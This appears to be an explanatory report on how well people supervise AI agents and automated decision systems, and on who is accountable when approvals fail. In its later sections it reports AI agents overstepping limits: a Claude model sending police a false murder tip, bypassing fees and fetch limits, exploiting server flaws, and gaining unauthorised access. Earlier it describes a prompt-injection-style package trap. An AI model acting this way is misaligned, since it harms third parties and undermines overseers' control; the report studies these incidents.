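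Better prompts also take longer to read. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on the short version and 55 minutes on the best one, so giving developers the information they need to judge a request can leave them too little time to read it. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, and suggest that future studies vary the share of requests that are unsafe.

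Reports of real damage are consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105 of these reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases that people chose to report, so they don't show how often approvals go wrong.

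Willison describes a similar trap. A software package tells the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, and the fetch command runs a second, malicious package that steals data. He is not sure that any version of auto mode could stop this. Even an alert person would probably not stop it if they saw only the second package's name.

People do much better when they can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were described in plain language. People who had to approve or refuse every action refused 59.6% of those that went beyond the task, more than four times the testers' rate.

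The two rates measure different things, though. Yan's participants may have liked some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 approved and which would do little harm. They also saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which went beyond the task. The clear language, the short session or the high share of questionable requests could explain the result.

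### Developers who know the risks

General warnings about AI agents don't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The seven types included reading passwords and running destructive commands.

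The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve carelessly see more incidents. Whatever the reason, someone who knows that agents can be dangerous may still not recognise the danger in a particular command.

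Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is small, so carelessness as a character trait doesn't explain the results well. The same person can be careful with code, which they can read and may have to maintain, but careless with a prompt that interrupts them.

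Trust and lack of time probably both contribute. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, which is consistent with greater trust. But 69% of all respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. The survey is self-reported, and the answers don't distinguish developers who trust the agent from those who have given up keeping pace.

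### What approval rates can show

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is, by itself, poor evidence of how carefully users read them. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous actions would approve 99.9%. Users refuse 3%, about 30 times as many as that reviewer would, presumably often because they want the agent to do something else.

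Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They are evidently willing to refuse an agent, so general passivity can't explain the 97% approval rate.

One likely reason is that a plan gives people something to judge. Wang, Li and Tian observe in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that approval systems usually give people the most useful information for plans and file edits, while prompts for individual commands are often a single line of code. Plans also arrive less often, and rejecting one may save the agent an hour of work in the wrong direction.

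But a user may reject a safe plan because it is too complicated or uses the wrong tool, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often people notice danger. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the tester experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions at least concerns real work. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Serious means graded 7 or more on a scale from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). Unrequested harm was more common in manual sessions at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

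The difference could still come from how sessions were selected for the comparison. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in at least 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. The systems might flag auto mode sessions more often if they also flag those in which auto mode blocked a dangerous attempt, which would add harmless sessions to the auto mode group. Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. The comparison supports the tester study but would be weak evidence by itself.

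### When asking more often makes things worse

Because attention declines, an extra prompt can do more harm than good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. An automatic check gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many prompts they have seen:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

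Here *ℓ* is the number of prompts so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before their attention declines. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th prompt, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous enough to need approval or a block. At a capacity of 25, the safest policy refers 80 of the 125 actions (64%), and about 35 of the dangerous ones (42%) get through. If the check refers all 125 actions, about 47 of the dangerous ones (57%) get through.

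The reviewer who sees every prompt does worse because harmless prompts use up attention before later ones arrive. That reviewer reads the last 61 of 125 prompts at the lowest level of attention, while a reviewer who sees only 80 reads the last 16 at that level. Turan found the same pattern for capacities of 10 and 50.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the check refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer will have seen 44 prompts after 50 harmless actions, and a malicious action that comes next has a 40% chance of getting through. If the check refers only 26%, the reviewer will have seen about 13 prompts and, in the model, still catches the malicious action.

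Turan acknowledges that the result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that he chose the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. He also notes that the reviewer in the model never recovers. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous because he deliberately picked hard cases, whereas dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work.

It was unclear which actions were dangerous. Turan had an AI model label them in the role of three different reviewers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these AI personas did.

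The most important difference from real life is probably that Turan's fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, while Anthropic's fresh testers caught about 17%. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. The reviewer then catches about 10% of the dangerous actions if the check refers all 125 actions in random order, and about 12% if it refers only the 83 dangerous ones.

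Asking for approval of every action is still worse, but only by about two percentage points, and a check that could pick out exactly the dangerous actions would make the reviewer unnecessary. Turan's warning against unnecessary prompts is sound, but with reviewers like Anthropic's testers, fewer prompts would not make human approval reliable.

### Officials who disagreed but did not overrule

Some reviewers in public offices also go along with a computer, but not always because they have stopped paying attention. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the program calculated the profile. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of people were put in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.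 People in the third profile could apply for very little.

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the program but reluctant to overrule it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of staff called the program useless for their everyday work. Many of them nevertheless let its decisions stand.

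Fatigue is a poor explanation for this, because tired reviewers miss mistakes and these officials had noticed plenty wrong with the program. Some also worked around it without openly correcting it. According to GISWatch, staff sometimes adjusted a profile to match what the unemployed person expected, which they had some room to do because they chose which answers to enter.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point instead to policy and job-centre conditions, including electronic surveillance, management and workload. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same program, adds professional and technical factors, and notes that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits. Officials may have to explain why they openly overruled a computer, but they usually don't have to explain accepting its result.

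A low rate of formal overrides can therefore mean that staff agree with the computer, that they have stopped looking, or that they disagree without formally overriding it. The British visa officers in Croydon, by contrast, decided against about 18% of the green and red ratings, despite a heavy workload and the extra review by a manager.

Workload and incentives seem to explain the public record better than fatigue does, including the case of the German tax officials who skipped checks on randomly selected returns. Developers have a more direct incentive to approve commands. Nobody punishes them for refusing, but each refusal delays their own work.

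### What might help

Reducing the number of prompts is the obvious remedy for fatigue, and Anthropic's results give a rough idea of how much it can help. A developer who sees too few prompts to tire of them might catch 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, but would still miss about five out of six.

In Yan's study, fewer prompts did not help people block more overreach. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They got 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every action. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. For another group, a model filtered out some of the safe actions. That group got 10 prompts and blocked 53.9% of overreaching actions,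 no better than people who saw all 18 prompts and blocked 59.6%.

Yan could not determine why the people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. The sessions were too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts might still help over a working day. The study suggests that "ask me" feels like a safe choice even to people who usually say yes.

There is more evidence for giving people better information, at least when they take the time to read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether the user could undo the action, which would help a developer decide how carefully to read each one. This works only if the information comes from a reliable source, since an agent that misunderstands a command may also be wrong about whether the user can undo it.

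Approving a whole plan replaces many small questions with one that people seem more willing to answer. The 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but the agent may still depart from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should take reviewers' needs as seriously as agents' abilities. Their recommendations include planting known errors, which an office can also do to test the staff who check its software. When real dangers are very rare, planted errors give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

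Estimating a single reviewer's detection rate of around 17% to within 10 percentage points takes about 54 planted commands, or a year at one a week, so it makes more sense to pool the results of a whole team. The planted commands must also resemble real ones, or people will learn to recognise the tests. If a company uses the results to rate its employees, some are likely to refuse too many commands or warn each other when a test is under way.

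An easier sign of trouble to monitor is review time that keeps falling while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues list this as a possible signal of waning attention, though an experienced developer may also have become faster at recognising harmless commands. A few planted cases could show which explanation is right.

Rotation and breaks should work if people are tired, but those who have formed a habit may resume it as soon as they return. In Anthropic's study, even full rest would presumably have brought testers back only to about 17%. A developer who works alone also has nobody to swap with.

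If two reviewers each catch 17% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.83², or about 31%. If both are worn out and each catches only 5%, together they catch just under 10%. Real pairs will probably do worse, because two people tend to overlook the same things and each may rely on the other.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that a reviewer should not be someone who benefits from the approval. A developer waiting for an agent to finish benefits every time they approve a prompt. A colleague with no deadline at stake would be a suitable second reviewer, but reading hundreds of routine commands a day would take too much of their time. It is reasonable to have a colleague review a few changes to a live system each week, given a readable plan and half an hour to study it.

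## Accountability gaps: who decided when a machine sorts and a person signs

Suppose the colleague reads the plan and approves the change, which then wipes out a day of customers' orders. The company can look up in seconds who approved it. It will take longer to work out why the change looked safe, and longer still to settle who should pay: the colleague, the developer who started the agent, their employer, or the company that built the agent.

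People use "accountability" for all of these:

- **Tracing** a decision means reconstructing which steps led to it and who or what took each one.
- **Explaining** it means giving reasons that the person affected can check and dispute.
- **Liability** means bearing the consequences, for example by paying compensation.

A record of an action, a duty to justify it, and liability for it can each exist without the others. An agent's log may contain every command but no reason for any of them. An employer usually has to pay for damage that an employee causes at work, even if nobody finds out how it happened. A Canadian visa officer has to justify a refusal, but if a court finds the reasons inadequate, it normally just sends the application to another officer.

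### Three gaps

The first gap arises when a request is approved without anyone reading it. When ACC's software accepts a claim, nobody at ACC has judged it. Staff can trace the result to the values behind the score, but if the claim was invalid, they can explain the mistake only by explaining the model. This matters little while ACC bears the cost, but it matters more when an agent deletes a colleague's branch, because the colleague will want to know who thought the deletion was a good idea when perhaps nobody had considered it.

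Another gap arises when an officer refuses an application that a machine referred to her. She can explain the refusal, but not why this application was referred while a similar one was approved automatically. The applicant can challenge the refusal but usually not the referral, which isn't formally a decision. Applicants who are approved after a long wait, like some in the Canadian audit of waiting times, have no refusal to challenge.

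The last is the distant threshold. When ACC's managers raised the target for automatic acceptance, they changed how thousands of claims were handled without meeting any of the claimants. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm such a choice can do. Its designers calculated welfare debts from average income, although the law required them to use the income actually earned in each fortnight. Huggins's *Addressing Disconnection* reports that the scheme sent out more than a million initial letters between July 2016 and April 2019. The government later agreed to a settlement worth at least A$1.8 billion, so taxpayers bore the liability instead of the people who chose the formula.

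Australian law is hard to apply to those people. Huggins explains that the rule against bias concerns the mind of the official who makes the decision, and that a programmer is probably too remote from the decision to count. Federal courts also can't review a formula in advance, because they need a dispute about someone's actual rights or duties. If a formula approves too many people, such a dispute may never arise, since those who benefit have no reason to sue.

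### What a signature is supposed to prove

The usual answer to these worries is that a person signed, so a person is responsible. IRCC advises its minister to say that officers make all refusals and "remain accountable for outcomes". Written out in full, the argument needs more than a signature:

1. A particular person made the final decision.
2. They had the knowledge to judge the case.
3. They had time to use that knowledge.
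4. They had the authority to decide otherwise.
5. They were free to use that authority without suffering for it.
6. Therefore, they are responsible for the decision.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the middle four premises. Someone who signs for a sealed parcel confirms that it arrived, not that the contents are intact.

Two public bodies have published similar conditions, but for judging whether a person was sufficiently involved rather than whom to blame. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out its conditions in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The NSW Ombudsman, which handles complaints about public services in New South Wales, sets out its own in *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*.

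| Premise | ICO | NSW Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; attention to the relevant data | Access to the source information; an understanding of the system; the ability to give full reasons |
| Time | Involvement before the decision takes effect | Enough time to consider the output and the person's circumstances |
| Authority | Discretion and authority to change the decision | Authority to reject or override the output |
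| Freedom | A real influence on the outcome | A practical ability to override, not just one on paper |

The ICO wants these conditions met for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they miss some decisions, and designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either. ACC's weekly sample of 650 claims would therefore not make its other automatic approvals human decisions under the British test. The ICO also treats approving a visa or benefit as a decision with legal effect, just like refusing one. A British office could still automate approvals, but it would have to follow the rules for automated decisions, even if officers handled the refusals.

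Simple rules that a person has set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, are an exception. An eligibility rule written by officers might qualify if it is simple enough. ACC's score probably would not, because it evaluates information about the individual.

#### Knowledge

IRCC keeps its sorting rules from officers so that the rules don't sway them. This protects applicants from double counting, but the officer who refuses an application can't explain how it was sorted. Officers who knew the rules could explain more but might judge less independently.

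Dividing the responsibility makes more sense. The officer can answer for the refusal, which is based on the file, while someone who knows the rules answers for the referral and the wait. IRCC's talking point for the minister covers only the refusal.

An agent's user often doesn't know what a command will do, simply because the prompt doesn't show it. Given the low detection rates in Anthropic's tester study, a click on "approve" is poor evidence that the user understood the action.

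#### Time

The visa officers in Croydon who had six minutes per decision had time to read a simple file but hardly any to investigate a doubtful one. The timing of a review also matters. A developer who reads an agent's log in the evening may find a mistake, but only after the agent has acted. Under the ICO's conditions, such a review would come too late to count as involvement in the decision.

#### Authority and freedom

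Authority is the easiest premise to satisfy. Visa officers may approve or refuse applications, and developers may reject any command they see. Authority is also easy to prove because it is written into job descriptions and manuals, which may be why organisations emphasise it.

Freedom to disagree is much harder to establish. Staff in Polish job centres could overrule the profiling program but seldom did, and in Croydon, disagreeing with a red or green rating triggered a manager's review. The NSW Ombudsman warns of "technology complacency", in which a system's outputs gradually come to determine decisions that people formally make. This can happen so slowly that nobody ever decides to hand over control.

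One argument for holding signers responsible is that people shouldn't sign what they don't understand. This is fair to a senior engineer who can hold up a release and ask questions. It is less fair to a junior officer with a daily target, who would soon lose the job by holding up every file. Responsibility should therefore depend on how much the signer knew, how much time they had and how free they were to refuse. A signer who had the facts, half an hour and a real veto should answer for the decision. One who had none of these may still deserve some blame for going along, but the managers who arranged the work deserve more.

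### The person who absorbs the blame

When the premises fail, the person who signed often gets the blame anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

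One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts concentrated on the mistakes the operators made, but the panel had misled them about whether the plant was losing cooling water.

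Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Automation had handled the easy flying, and the pilots had to take over when flying was hardest.

Like the light on the panel, a permission prompt can mislead. It may show the correct command without showing what it will do to the files. If the command destroys something, the log will show that the user approved it. Elish's cases show how blame can shift towards an operator, but they don't establish how often it does. They also don't show that operators are blameless, since a pilot can handle an emergency badly even when the manufacturer shares the fault.

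### When the sorting is itself the decision

If the final signature means little, a court can treat an earlier step as the decision. The EU's Court of Justice did this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

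The court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly made no decision.

The test works well for automated sorting, although the ruling concerned credit. A visa officer who refuses nearly every application with a red label draws strongly on the label, but an officer who doesn't receive the software's analysis and approves most referred cases probably doesn't draw strongly on it. How an office uses a score therefore matters more than what the office calls it. The test is less useful to someone whose only complaint is that sorting made them wait, because there may be no adverse decision that drew on the score.

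#### Australia: a letter without a decision

The Australian case *Pintarich* was almost the reverse. As Huggins recounts, Mr Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax and interest and asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an official typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter. It said the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, a sum that supposedly included the interest. The official sent the letter without checking it. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time, but eight months later another official told him the letter had been a mistake.

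In 2018 the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so the letter contained no decision.

Justice Kerr disagreed. The official had been in charge of the request, discussed it with Pintarich and his accountant, and typed in the figures himself. Kerr thought the office should not be able to disown the result, and that the legal idea of a decision had to account for automation.

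*Pintarich* is worrying for approval-only systems because the letter was favourable. An applicant may rely on an automatic approval and then learn that, legally, nobody had made a decision. Huggins also cites a warning that the ruling creates a "perverse incentive", because an agency might escape court review by removing people from the process altogether. Some Australian laws avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's, but the tax official's template letter had no such protection.

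#### Canada: judging only the reasons

Canada has dealt with this question in section 186.1 of its Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which allows the minister or an officer to use an automated system to make a decision. An automatic approval should therefore count as a decision even if no officer thought about it. The section is not limited to approvals, so IRCC could drop its ban on automatic refusals without Parliament amending it.

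The courts have said less about sorting. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an officer refused a work permit, and the applicant objected to the use of Chinook, a program that condenses applications for officers. The Federal Court judge said that an officer had made the decision, even if artificial intelligence had assembled some of the material. The court only had to consider whether the decision was reasonable.

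IRCC says that Chinook isn't AI and only changes how it displays information, so the case didn't directly test the software that approves eligibility. But the same reasoning would probably apply to a refusal after automatic sorting. It protects applicants against bad reasons, whoever or whatever prepared the file, but doesn't help them find out why the software referred them. Applicants who have waited too long can ask the court to order a decision, but this addresses only the delay.

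### What applicants can and cannot find out

Das and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared IRCC's official account of its visitor visa system with what applicants write online. They took the official account from the impact assessment and the National Research Council's review, and the applicants' accounts from 3,227 posts on five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, dating from June 2021 to September 2025.

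A program grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers then read and interpreted the groups. Only three of the 42 topics were specifically about visitor visas: reasons for refusal, waiting times, and when and how to apply. These three made up about 5% of the material, or roughly 160 posts. Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience.

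The *epistemic* asymmetry is that the reviewers could examine the decision tree, which they praised as transparent, while applicants have to guess. One person wrote that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour layover, partly because of insufficient funds. The friend had declared C$1,500 and couldn't tell how much would have been enough. The published assessment would not have helped, because only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer, and many of the documents it mentions, such as records of bias tests, are not public.

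The *jurisdictional* asymmetry is that the official documents describe one procedure for everybody, while applicants wonder whether their passport, a US visa or their choice of visa centre will affect the result.

The *temporal-relational* asymmetry concerns waiting, which is treated as minor in the assessment but can disrupt a family's plans. People on the forums try to predict the wait themselves. One noted that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, and another replied that their own visa had taken 270.

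The forums are also less useful to people with unusual cases, who may find none like their own, than to people with ordinary cases, who can find many. Unusual cases are often the ones the software refers to a person, so the people who most need an explanation may get the least help from other applicants.

The posts can't show that automation caused any of this. Besides being biased by who chooses to post, the sample lacks deleted posts, and the writers rarely mention software. An officer, not a program, refused the friend with the layover. The study is good evidence that official transparency doesn't reach applicants, but a department without software could send equally unhelpful letters. Testing whether automation is responsible would require a comparison with visa programmes that don't use automatic sorting.

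### Who answers for an agent

An applicant at least knows which department to complain to, but with AI agents, the user, the employer and the vendor may each have made part of the decision.

Anthropic describes an internal incident in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Suppose instead that the action had gone through and an intruder had later used the role to steal customers' data.

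| How the action came to run | What the user decided | What others decided |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved a prompt | To allow this action, as far as they understood it | The vendor chose what the prompt showed |
| The user switched on automatic checking | To rely on the check | The vendor wrote most of the rules |
| The vendor made checking the default | To give the task and leave the setting alone, perhaps without noticing it | The vendor chose both the rules and the starting mode |
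| The employer imposed checking | To give the task | The employer chose the mode, and the vendor wrote most of the rules |

The user who approved the prompt has the most to explain, if the prompt named the role and the user could have known what it allowed. A user who deliberately switched on the check made a broader decision. They can reasonably say they never saw this action, but they should be able to explain why they trusted the check with access to the company's cloud.

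When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it notified people who had not chosen a mode themselves, and they could switch back with a keystroke. They had a choice, but many people never change a setting, and by choosing for those who don't, the vendor takes on more responsibility for the result.

Anthropic's evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do is a good reason to make it the default, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the harm caused by the commands that still get through. Many governments recommend vaccines because they prevent far more harm than they cause, and still compensate the few people who are injured by one.

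An employer can also take the choice away from its staff. Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees, and administrators can enforce one mode for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. This may change little for a customer whose data was stolen, since employers generally pay outsiders for damage done by their staff, but it matters more inside the company. A manager who imposed the check shouldn't discipline an employee for an action the check let through, unless the employee's instructions were careless.

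#### What the courts have settled so far

There is little case law on agents, but courts have been unwilling to let a company blame its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian ruling against Air Canada, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

They also cite *Mobley v Workday*, a US case about software that screens job applicants. In 2024 a judge allowed a claim to proceed that the vendor, Workday, had acted on behalf of the employers who used its software. The ruling did not decide the claim, but it suggests that an injured person may be able to pursue the vendor as well as the company that deployed the system. Neither case concerned a programming agent. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 over incidents involving its agents, may test more directly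 what safeguards a developer owes the public.

### A false tip to the police

The clearest recent example of an unread approval happened in a test with no customer involved. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model came across a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form.

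The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions had banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but had not banned submitting forms.

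The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and called the delay unacceptable. If Anthropic had not told them, they would probably have had no reason to connect another useless tip with an AI company.

Nobody at Anthropic decided to mislead the police, and nobody approved the form. The relevant human decision was what to put on the list of banned actions, and the list's author presumably never thought of a murder investigation. This is also a case of the distant threshold. A permission prompt might have worked here, since "Send this tip about a murder to the police?" is far easier to judge than a line of code. But when a test runs automatically on random pages, nobody is waiting to answer the prompt.

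Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. In the remaining incidents, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on servers, bypassed a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on fetching pages. Some affected sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each of those agencies and briefed the White House.

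Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude gets around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence may be easier to find afterwards, because the log will often contain a failed attempt followed by a workaround. In Philadelphia, the agent filled in a form that accepted its entry, so the log contained no failure to attract attention.

### What a log can prove

Action logs are the most common remedy for accountability gaps, and a necessary one. Without a log, Anthropic could not have known what its model sent, but a log helps only if someone checks the relevant entries.

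Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company's models might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and reported them in July. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

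Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person would have needed about 90 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each, so a model had to do it, and somebody has to be accountable for how well that model reads.

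A log also needs to contain the right facts. NSW Ombudsman advises agencies to include in their reasons the extent of automation, the information the system processed, and the date and version of the technology. For an agent, a useful record would contain:

- the action and the version of the check that allowed it
- exactly what the prompt displayed, if there was one
- who chose the permission mode: the user, the employer or the vendor
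- the instruction that the check treated as consent

With these facts, an investigator could distinguish the four arrangements in the earlier table. Recording how long a prompt stayed open would help too, but it would let employers time their staff, and people might leave prompts open just to look careful.

Even a complete log doesn't establish liability. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for that agent. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, such as a company. They are promoting their own design, but a register of this kind would have let the Philadelphia police learn at once whose agent had written to them. It would work only if agents had to identify themselves, and it still wouldn't show whether the registered company could have prevented the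 harm.

### Does naming an approver help?

Some organisations may want to go further and attach a named person to each risky action, in the hope that people read more carefully when their name is on the decision. The objection is that this only shifts the blame to the approver. If the approver still has only seconds to judge an unclear command, the company has deliberately built what Elish calls a crumple zone.

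Naming an approver can also make that person too cautious. Suppose an action is worth $500 to the company and has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $100, so the company should go ahead. But if the approver gets blamed for damage and gets no credit for finished work, refusing is always safer for the approver. In a public office, a similar incentive would lead officers to refuse doubtful applicants or leave them waiting.

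The objection rules out naming someone who lacks knowledge, time, authority or freedom. It is weaker if the named person has all four, and weaker still if that person also sets the threshold. Since 2016, Britain has required banks to assign areas of responsibility to named senior managers. Regulators can penalise a manager when something goes wrong in their area, but only if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Having to defend those steps gives a manager a reason to find out how the system works.

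A company could do the same for its agents. One person would own the permission settings. That person could tighten them and would have to share the results of random checks with the rest of the company. If an agent deleted a colleague's branch, the owner would have to explain why the settings allowed it, even if nobody had seen the command.

The EU's AI Act combines parts of these remedies for high-risk systems, including many used in migration, public benefits and credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, among other things, understand their limits, avoid relying too much on their recommendations and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

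As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation should check the current timetable before relying on these duties. Whether they apply depends on the system's purpose. An agent that helps decide who gets a benefit may be high-risk, while one that repairs a clinic's booking website generally is not, even if both run on the same model and ask for approval in the same way.
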